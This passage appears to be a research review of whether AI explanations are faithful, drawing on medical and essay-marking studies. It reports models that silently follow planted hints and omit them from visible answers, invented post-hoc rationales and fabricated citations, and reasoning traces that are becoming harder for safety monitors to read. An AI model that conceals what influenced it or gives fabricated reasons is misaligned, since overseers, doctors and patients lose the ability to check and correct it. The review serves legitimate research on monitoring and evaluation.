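Deletions also corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong (31% versus 5% for ChatGPT). But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and on questions that were difficult for it, simply asking again might have changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues accept that the blanked-out text could have affected the models, and describe the result as likely evidence of unfaithfulness rather than proof.

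#### How doctors and lay readers rated the replies

In a separate experiment, each model answered 30 questions from a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated every reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
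| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay readers: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay readers: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and completeness but almost none in logical consistency, so a reply could be logically consistent and still be less accurate. Lay readers trusted the models almost equally, rating ChatGPT 3.98 and Claude 3.91. They tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated those replies as more accurate and complete.

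Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the question and the reply. They could judge whether the medicine was right and whether the reply made sense, but not what had driven it. The ratings are better evidence about plausibility and how poorly a lay reader's trust matches medical accuracy.

#### Chest X-rays

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They made controlled changes to the text or image and scored the models' explanations on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether the explanation identifies what influenced the answer) and how well the confidence of the wording fitted the case.

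Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution, and open-source models scored 1.4%. The gap on clinical fidelity was much smaller, at 36.1% against 31.7%. Some open-source models matched the commercial ones on final-answer accuracy, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would have missed the difference in explanations.

Moll and colleagues also found that text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did. That matters for radiology, where the image is supposed to be the main evidence. A model that acknowledged a planted cue didn't necessarily base its explanation on the X-ray.

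The scores warrant some caution. Four readers checked them, and the scoring method agreed well with radiologists on attribution (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), moderately on fidelity (0.39) and hardly at all on confidence (0.09).

### Influences that appear in the trace but not in the answer

A patient or student who receives an AI's explanation usually sees only the reply, not the reasoning trace. Young measured how much the two differ, using 12 open-weight models whose full traces are available. The models answered 498 general-knowledge and science questions that came with misleading hints of six types, such as a professor's opinion, an earlier answer or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the models gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

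| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In both the trace and the visible answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the visible answers would have missed the hint in two thirds of these cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who also read the reasoning traces.

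The share of cases with the hint only in the trace varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For GPT-OSS-120B, which a hospital could run on its own computers, it was 93.0%, and none of the model's 819 visible answers mentioned the hint. A hospital that saved only the visible answers would lose nearly all the evidence of such influences.

Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. When the models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both places 58.8% of the time, but when they matched an earlier answer, they mentioned it only in the trace 72.2% of the time. The same could happen in marking if a prompt included the student's previous mark. The model might suggest a similar mark, note this in the trace, and give the teacher a rationale that discussed only the essay.

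Young also read more than 60 cases closely. In the models with the largest gaps, the visible answer was usually a single letter with no reasoning, so 55.4% is a poor estimate of how often models give false reasons. Some answers did contain invented reasons. On a question about urinary catheters in patients with diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's trace included a good medical argument for option B, but the model followed the hint and chose D. Its visible answer supported D with a mechanism involving diluted urine that did not appear in the trace.

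#### What a keyword search can miss

Young's software counted a hint as mentioned if certain words appeared. For a professor's opinion, the words were "professor", "expert" and "authority". This method misses paraphrases, such as "the person asking seems to know the subject".

It can also count words that have nothing to do with the hint. The list for one hint type included "source" and the list for another included "evaluation", and either word could easily turn up in a discussion of the question itself. Traces typically ran to thousands of tokens, while many answers were a single letter, so accidental matches would be much more common in the traces and would make the gap look larger than it was. Young says the net effect of a more sensitive method is uncertain, and notes that in another of his studies the choice of method alone shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

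Two other details affect the totals. About 6.5% of the responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off a mention of the hint. Young also counted a response as influenced if it matched the hint instead of the correct answer, but a model could occasionally have made the same mistake without the hint and so had nothing to acknowledge.

#### Information that arrives in a retrieved document

In most hint tests, the hint is part of the user's question. A clinic's assistant also gets information by searching the patient's record, as it did with the radiologist's report. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hint's source makes a difference.

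Researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with clues to what the user would prefer to hear. Some clues were in the user's message, and others came back from a software tool. Some stated the preference outright, while others, such as emails, required the model to infer it. The researchers asked another model to judge whether each reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the clue.

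They combined two rates into a measure of silent influence:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

For example, if half the answers follow the clue and 40% of those have a trace that records the decision to follow it, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the clue with no record of that decision in the trace.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Figures from a second judging model were higher throughout but showed the same two patterns.

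Political opinions are very different from lung nodules, and the researchers supplied the tool's result instead of letting the models search. The finding is still relevant to the clinic because its assistant works mostly from retrieved documents. If one of those documents had led the model to leave out the scan, the trace might have been less likely to mention that influence than if the doctor had typed the same words.

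### The case for listening to explanations

The studies so far looked for causes that explanations leave out. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked what explanations get right. They reasoned that if an explanation reports how a model makes its decisions, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

Here is how they tested this with a model that judges whether patients have heart disease:

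1. The model judges one patient and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same dataset, who differs in one or two details, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the answer and the details of the second patient. It predicts what the first model will say about the second patient.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
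5. The first model judges the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Over 100 cases, the explanations reduce the predictor's errors from 30 to 21, which is 30% fewer. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction with explanations, 0 would mean they didn't help, and a negative number would mean they made the predictions worse.

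Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, using five predictors. The models' overall gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The last column below gives the share of explanations that were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Highly misleading |
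|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |

Very small models gave the worst explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models weren't reliably better. The main results are for explanations in the visible reply, but Mayne and colleagues drew the same conclusion from reasoning traces.

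The average gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although that principle implied it would drive on again.

#### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

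An explanation could help a predictor just because it is sensible. For example, an explanation that age matters for heart disease is useful whether or not it describes the model's own calculation. To separate this general usefulness from information about the model itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

Models' own explanations were slightly better than those from other models. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. The difference for the other families was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this advantage, which was consistent across all five families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from a model with no access to the first one's internals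 still provided most of the benefit, so a gain of 30% does not mean that an explanation captured 30% of the true cause.

Without explanations, the predictors also too often expected the answer to change when a detail changed, and explanations helped correct this. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. A well-informed doctor might likewise learn less from an explanation than these averages suggest, though the study didn't test people.

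Every task had two possible answers, and nearly all the data came from tables of facts. Applying the measure to free text, such as a follow-up plan, is still an open problem. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### Why both sets of findings can be true

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An explanation can leave out one particular cause, which is what a hint test checks for, and still convey something useful about the model's decisions across many cases, which is what the predictive measure tests.

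Suppose an AI essay marker bases its marks mostly on the quality of the argument but takes off a mark for essays under 800 words. Its rationales discuss only the argument. Reading them would help a teacher predict its marks, because the quality of the argument does affect them. But if a test varied only the length and the mark changed, the rationales would not explain why. Nor would they help a student understand why a strong 700-word essay had lost a mark.

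The tests also use different situations. Hints are meant to push a model towards an answer it would otherwise reject, and the model then has to reconcile the hint with conflicting information. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary variations between cases, where nothing obvious would lead the model to leave anything out. They argue that hint tests are losing their value because newer models follow hints less often. That may be true of some hints, such as answer position in the study by Afolabi and colleagues, but three leading models of 2025 in that study followed a direct wrong hint at least 74% of the time.

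A gain of 30% still leaves 70% of the errors. Some of those are unavoidable, because a model that gives varying answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen 3 32B, this randomness limited the possible gain to 78%. The gain from the explanations was 36%, so they were useful but left out a good deal.

An average over thousands of cases is relevant to a hospital choosing between products, but a patient or student has only one explanation. Even with the better models, about one explanation in fifteen misled every predictor, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones did.

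### Applying the tests to an essay mark

None of these studies used student essays, so the student can't use their percentages to judge how far to trust the rationale for the 11. But the school could use the same methods on its own marking tool.

For a hint test, the school could add a line to the prompt saying that the student's last essay got 15. It would run the original and altered prompts 20 times each and compare the marks. If the average rose from 11 to 13, the extra line had an effect, and the school could then check whether any of the rationales mentioned that line. Other lines could give the student's predicted grade or another examiner's opinion, both of which a real marking system might contain.

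Measuring predictive value would take more work. Teachers could read an essay and its mark, then predict the tool's mark for a slightly different version, first without the rationale and then with it. Exact marks out of 20 are hard to predict, so the school could count a prediction within one mark as right. If the rationales didn't improve the predictions, they would be of little use to a student who wanted to know what the tool gives marks for.

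The rationale implies that the essay would have got a higher mark for argument if it had weighed the opposing view. The school could test this by adding a second paragraph that does so more prominently than the disputed one, and seeing whether the mark rises. If it never does, the rationale is bad advice for students about how this tool marks, even if the 11 was fair.

### Newer models write less down

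All of these methods depend on models continuing to write out their reasoning, and in autumn 2026 developers reported that some new models reveal less of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, gives the clearest account. It reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's traces compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the main safety points of the launch.

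OpenAI measured this by asking another model, the monitor, questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI made a small change to the input and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. The score reflects both the influences the monitor caught and its false alarms, so a monitor that always answered yes would score badly.

Astra scored lower than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its traces were shorter and often left out evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, much of the difference disappeared.

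The gap didn't close in Patient Opinion, one of the two sets of health questions. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change, even when the traces were long. Astra did cite the change in its final answers more often than the previous model did. Clinics that use hosted models may find this acceptable, since they see the answers and not the raw traces, but investigators who have access to the traces are worse off.

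Part of the reason may be that Astra needs to write less. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without written reasoning, with difficulty measured in minutes. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An empty trace is therefore no longer good evidence that the model did little work on a problem. Such a model might well be able to draft a follow-up plan for one patient without writing down any steps.

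OpenAI says it is confident in releasing Astra because the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions. It also says that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether it can reverse the decline, and whether monitors that read activations could compensate for it.

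Other developers have noticed similar problems. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but judged its traces still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Its automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models.

The companies' traces are hard to compare for faithfulness because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. They recommend that developers give outsiders, including governments, accredited researchers and independent verification organisations, access to raw traces to check the published results. Their list does not include the hospitals and schools that use the models.

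## Justifications that a clinician, teacher or student can check

Reasoning traces and self-explanations are accounts of how an output arose, and the people affected by the output can rarely test them. A justification is easier to test, because the evidence for it lies outside the model. A rationale can be good as one and bad as the other, as these invented examples show:

| Rationale | Reports the cause? | Supports the result? |
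|---|---|---|
| "No repeat scan, because the nodule has not changed in five years." Older images confirm this, but the model never received them. | No | Yes |
| "No repeat scan, because the radiologist's report ranked last of nine documents." The ranking did cause the omission. | Yes | No |
| "4 for argument, because paragraphs 2 to 5 describe events without drawing conclusions." They do, but the model was responding to the essay's length. | No | Yes |
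| "4 for argument, because the student's last essay got 4." The prompt included the earlier mark, and it did lower this one. | Yes | No |

The first rationale would reassure the patient once a doctor had opened the older images, even though it doesn't explain why the model left out the scan. The second gives no medical reason to skip a scan, but the clinic would badly want to know about it, because the same ranking could affect other patients.

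The student needed only the essay to find that the rationale they received does not justify the 11. To defend the 11, the school has to give other reasons.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their example, if an AI reports only that a maze has a way out, a person can either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check the answer in seconds by tracing it.

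Whether a reader can use an explanation to check an answer matters more than the explanation's form. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but can't confirm that a film review is positive from highlighted praise, because the rest of the review may be negative. Of the 29 experimental results that Fok and Weld list, people and AI together clearly outperformed either alone in only five, and in all five people could use the explanations to check the answer.

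The saving depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a teacher needs time *T* to mark an essay alone and time *C* to check a suggested mark, which is right with probability *p*. If the check fails, the teacher marks the essay from scratch. The expected time is

C + (1 − p) × T

which is less than *T* only if *C* < *p* × *T*. If marking takes 12 minutes, checking takes 3 and the tool is right 80% of the time, the average is 5.4 minutes. If checking takes 10 minutes, the teacher would do better to ignore the tool. This assumes that the check catches every wrong mark, which is generous.

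#### Where the argument runs out

Some justifications can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but the maze may still have one if the path is faulty. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is closest. A path to one exit doesn't help much there, because the person has to compare it with paths to the other two.

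The follow-up plan has the same problem, since a reader can't tell from four sensible items that a fifth is missing. For a reader to check that the plan is complete, the assistant would have to list every outstanding recommendation in the record and show where the plan deals with it, or that it doesn't. An entry such as "Repeat chest scan: not in plan" would take only a second to read.

Other questions have no answer that anyone can check at the time. A predicted risk of relapse may be reasonable and still turn out wrong, and an essay mark is partly a matter of judgement. Sometimes an answer exists but there is no time to check it, as when a doctor is responding to an intensive care alarm. In such cases people have to rely on the system's past performance, and the checking has to happen before the hospital switches the system on.

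Checking a justification also takes knowledge. A doctor can compare a plan with a guideline, but many patients can't, so a justification written for the doctor may be useless to the patient.

Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness. This seems right for a doctor about to sign a plan, but it is a poor guide for a school that wants to know whether its tool penalises short essays. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for such auditing and for debugging.

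### What a citation can prove

The evidence a reader can check in a clinical answer is usually a citation or a passage retrieved from a document. US law on clinical software also considers whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes the first three questions below, and the fourth comes from research on citation faithfulness.

| Question about a citation | How to check |
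|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up |
| Does it support the statement? | Read the relevant passage |
| Is it adequate for this patient and decision? | Compare its date, study design and population with the case |
| Did the model use it? | Change or remove the passage and run the request again |

#### Sources that exist

Invented references have become less common but still occur. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that the model gave for orthopaedic recommendations. The model had fabricated 7.1% of them, and only 49.3% were correct in every detail. The most common mistake was a wrong PubMed number, which readers use to find a medical paper.

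A citation to a real but irrelevant paper can be more misleading than an invented one, because the reader can confirm that the paper exists. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, told three models with no database to search to cite PubMed numbers for every claim about six rare nerve and muscle diseases. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but only 15.3% of its 577 numbers led to a relevant paper, while 78.9% led to papers in unrelated fields and 5.9% matched no paper. A doctor who checked only that the papers existed would have accepted nearly all the citations.

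Tools that search the literature are less likely to fabricate references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for doctors, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated.

#### Sources that support the statement

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of medical answers, found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Ahmed and colleagues repeat the range but call the responses "unsupported", which is too strong, because a single unsupported statement is enough to make a response fail. If each statement has an independent 90% chance of being supported, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of ten-statement answers will be fully supported.

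Newer studies often evaluate individual statements. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September and examined the AI Overviews that appeared above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could score (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

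Ekenci and Altan (2026) reported a much better result in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*. They asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026. Two urologists judged that 80.1% of the sources fully supported the claims they were cited for in the first round, and 86.4% in the second. The share of high-quality sources rose more, from 77.4% to 96.9%, so some high-quality sources in the second round still didn't fully support the claims ChatGPT attributed to them.

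The gap between 57% and 86% doesn't show that ChatGPT is that much better than Google, because one figure is for statements and the other for sources. The cancer questions were also based on topics in a standard patient leaflet, while many of the questions put to Google were long and complicated. Agnoli and colleagues corrected their estimate for Google upwards from 47.1% because the software that judged its citations was stricter than people.

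More searching doesn't necessarily help. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write cited reports, on general topics. Among the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. With up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked, so a quick look at the report would not have revealed the decline.

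Doctors' own checks may miss these faults too. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described relying on gut feeling, rereading the answer, questioning the model further, or checking how reliable its sources were. An article in a good journal may still not contain the claim that the model cites it for.

Doctors also disagree about which answers are easy to verify. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare OpenEvidence with three general models. The physicians rated OpenEvidence highest for verifiability, but their agreement was barely better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the main analysis they saw the answers without the citations, so they were judging how verifiable an answer looked. OpenEvidence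 supplied most of the questions and emailed the survey.

#### Sources that the model used

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer first and then cite any retrieved page that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the page did not influence the answer.

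Ekenci and Altan, for example, asked ChatGPT for references only after it had answered, so the 86.4% measures how well it could find support for an existing answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the causal condition directly:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words of the answer into a passage that the model didn't cite for that sentence.
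3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% with a similar test, but didn't subtract cases where the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan used small open models, so their rates may not apply to the products that clinics buy.

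A citation added after the model wrote the plan is good enough for a doctor checking a drug dose, if the guideline recommends that dose. The citation would mislead an investigator who took it as a record of what shaped the plan. The logged search results are better evidence of what the model received, though they don't show what it used.

#### Good citations in an incomplete answer

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and readers can't detect missing content by checking the existing citations. The criteria were designed for slightly longer answers, which may have lowered the scores.

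*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate patient records, therefore scores citation precision and evidence coverage separately. Citation precision measures whether the cited evidence supports each claim, for the right patient and at the right time. Evidence coverage measures whether the system found and reported the evidence that the question required. If the follow-up plan had cited the record correctly for all four of its items but omitted a required fifth, the scan, its precision would have been 100% and its coverage 80%.

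### Quotations tied to the mark scheme

A teacher or student can check a mark in a similar way if each part of it comes with a quotation from the essay and the point in the mark scheme that the quotation is meant to meet. *Short Answer Grading Using One-shot Prompting and Text Similarity Scoring Model* (2023) uses the term "justification keys" for the parts of an answer that earn particular points. *AutoSCORE* (2025) describes a system that extracts the evidence for each criterion before scoring, so the evidence can at least affect the score.

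*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) adds an automatic check of cited evidence. Its system, RULERS, turns the mark scheme into a fixed checklist and splits the essay into sentences or paragraphs. A model decides each checklist item and cites evidence for the decision, and a rule tests whether that evidence is the kind the item requires. The software then averages the decisions and converts the average to a mark.

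Suppose the 8 marks for argument in the history essay came from eight yes-or-no items, and the model answered yes to four, giving a mark of 4. If one of the four rejected items was "weighs an opposing view", the student could point to the third page as evidence. Changing that answer to yes would raise the argument mark to 5 and the total to 12. RULERS, though, calibrates this raw score in a later step, so a student might not be able to recompute the final mark by hand.

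An automatic rule can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the essay. Judging whether the sentence weighs the opposing view or merely mentions it is harder, and two teachers might disagree. A quotation also can't show that something is absent. A teacher can refute the claim that the essay "never weighs the opposing view" by finding one paragraph that does, but would have to read the whole essay to confirm it.

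There is much less evidence about the accuracy of these links than about that of medical citations. The natural test is to have teachers highlight the passages that earn each point and compare them with the model's choices. Even a correct link doesn't guarantee a fair mark. Under the grading prompt in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model has to choose one item from each category of the mark scheme and add up their points. It could quote the real mistake in a student's proof and still choose an item that takes off too many points.

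Essays are harder still. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared structured questions, short essays and scientific plots. Where human markers disagreed, a model could match the overall spread of their marks without distinguishing stronger work from weaker. A history department could therefore have little reason to trust a mark of 11 on a particular essay, even if its tool's average looked right. Checking the quoted evidence for a sample of essays would be a better test than comparing averages.

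### AI-writing detectors

Suppose the school had also run the essay through a detector, which returned "87% AI-generated". The student can't look up a matching source, as they could with a plagiarism report, or point to a paragraph that proves the score wrong. Some detectors highlight suspicious sentences, but the highlights are also scores and give the student no criterion to dispute.

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

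perplexity = P(t₁, …, tₙ)^(−1/n)

Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity. People with a small vocabulary also write low-perplexity text, which detectors can mistake for AI writing. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native writers, but very few essays by American eighth-graders. OpenAI withdrew its detector the same year because of low accuracy. In the company's tests, it had caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

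Detectors and language models have both changed a lot since then, so these are not current error rates. A disciplinary panel needs to know how likely it is that a flagged student is innocent. Even for a very good detector, the panel can't work that out from error rates alone, because it also depends on how many of the essays are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 80 of those and 9 of the others, so about one accusation in ten is false. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 16 of those and about 10 of the others, so nearly four accusations in ten are false.

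With a version history, the student can show an early, clumsy draft of the disputed paragraph, the evening it moved to the third page, and the sentence that replaced a wrong date. The teacher can ask about any of these changes. The record isn't conclusive, but unlike a percentage, it lets them discuss the work itself.

Records of how an essay was written can help settle whether a student used AI. In 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades based on its replies. ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other users, so its replies were even weaker evidence than a detector score. The university later cleared several students, at least one of them because of timestamps in Google Docs, according to press reports. Another student admitted to having used ChatGPT in the course.

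A student who wrote the essay offline, or in a program that keeps no history, has no such defence. The school should not treat the missing record as evidence of guilt. It could ask the student to explain the argument in person, which would also give the teacher evidence to assess directly.

### Influences that a sound justification leaves out

Someone can check that the reasons given support a result and still not know whether other reasons would have supported a different one. Most essays contain both strong and weak paragraphs, so a model could quote three weak ones to justify a score of 11 or three strong ones to justify a 13, and every quotation would be accurate.

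An assistant can cite medical sources selectively in the same way. If two guidelines disagree about when to repeat a scan, it can cite the one that fits the plan it has drafted. A doctor who opens the citation will see support for the plan and may never learn of the other guideline. Asking the assistant for the best evidence against the plan would help, though it might leave something out of that answer too.

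An influence on the tool's results is harder to detect when each result is defensible. Suppose careful examiners would accept any mark from 10 to 12 for each of 200 essays. The tool gives mostly 12s to students with good spelling and mostly 10s to students with poor spelling, although spelling isn't in the mark scheme. Each mark could come with accurate quotations and a sound argument, and every appeal could fail. The school would find the pattern only by comparing marks across students, or by correcting the spelling in some essays and running them through the tool again.

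## What explanations do to the decisions of clinicians and teachers

A person makes the final decision with most of these tools, so an explanation is useful if that person decides better with it than without it. It should help doctors and teachers accept correct suggestions when they would otherwise have been wrong, and reject wrong suggestions when they would otherwise have been right. Rejecting wrong suggestions matters more for safety, because a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis on an AI's advice makes a mistake that would not have happened without the AI.

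Average accuracy can hide such mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in a share *p* of cases. Its advice raises people's accuracy by *g* in those cases and lowers it by *l* in the rest. Then

change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × l

If the AI is usually right, accuracy can rise even when people accept nearly every wrong suggestion. Researchers therefore need to include wrong suggestions and report the results for them separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so an explanation that only made people more compliant would have improved accuracy just as much.

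Ratings of trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes for this test. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. Those who accepted its biased advice more often, and so made more errors, also tended to rate it as more helpful.

### Heatmaps, before language models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one large early test, a trial by Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had systematically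 biased. About half also saw heatmaps of the X-rays, a kind of saliency map.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they lost to biased predictions, but that difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but a hospital could not have relied on heatmaps to protect its patients from a biased model.

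This result fits the wider research on medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, 15.7% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, then 87.7% with an AI's prediction, then 88.5% when a saliency map was added. The last increase was not statistically significant. Another of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and understandability, but those ratings are weak evidence that heatmaps would improve their diagnoses.

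### Written explanations of skin images

Jabbour and colleagues ran their trial between April 2022 and January 2023. Since then, language models have made it easy to attach a paragraph of reasons to any prediction. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares such paragraphs with older kinds of explanation. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

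In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical background each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 and wrong about 2. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence score. Depending on their group, they also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, a written explanation, or nothing else.

| Shown with the prediction | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
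|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations had the best average and did the most damage when the AI was wrong. The formula above shows how both can be true, since (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) is about 7.7.

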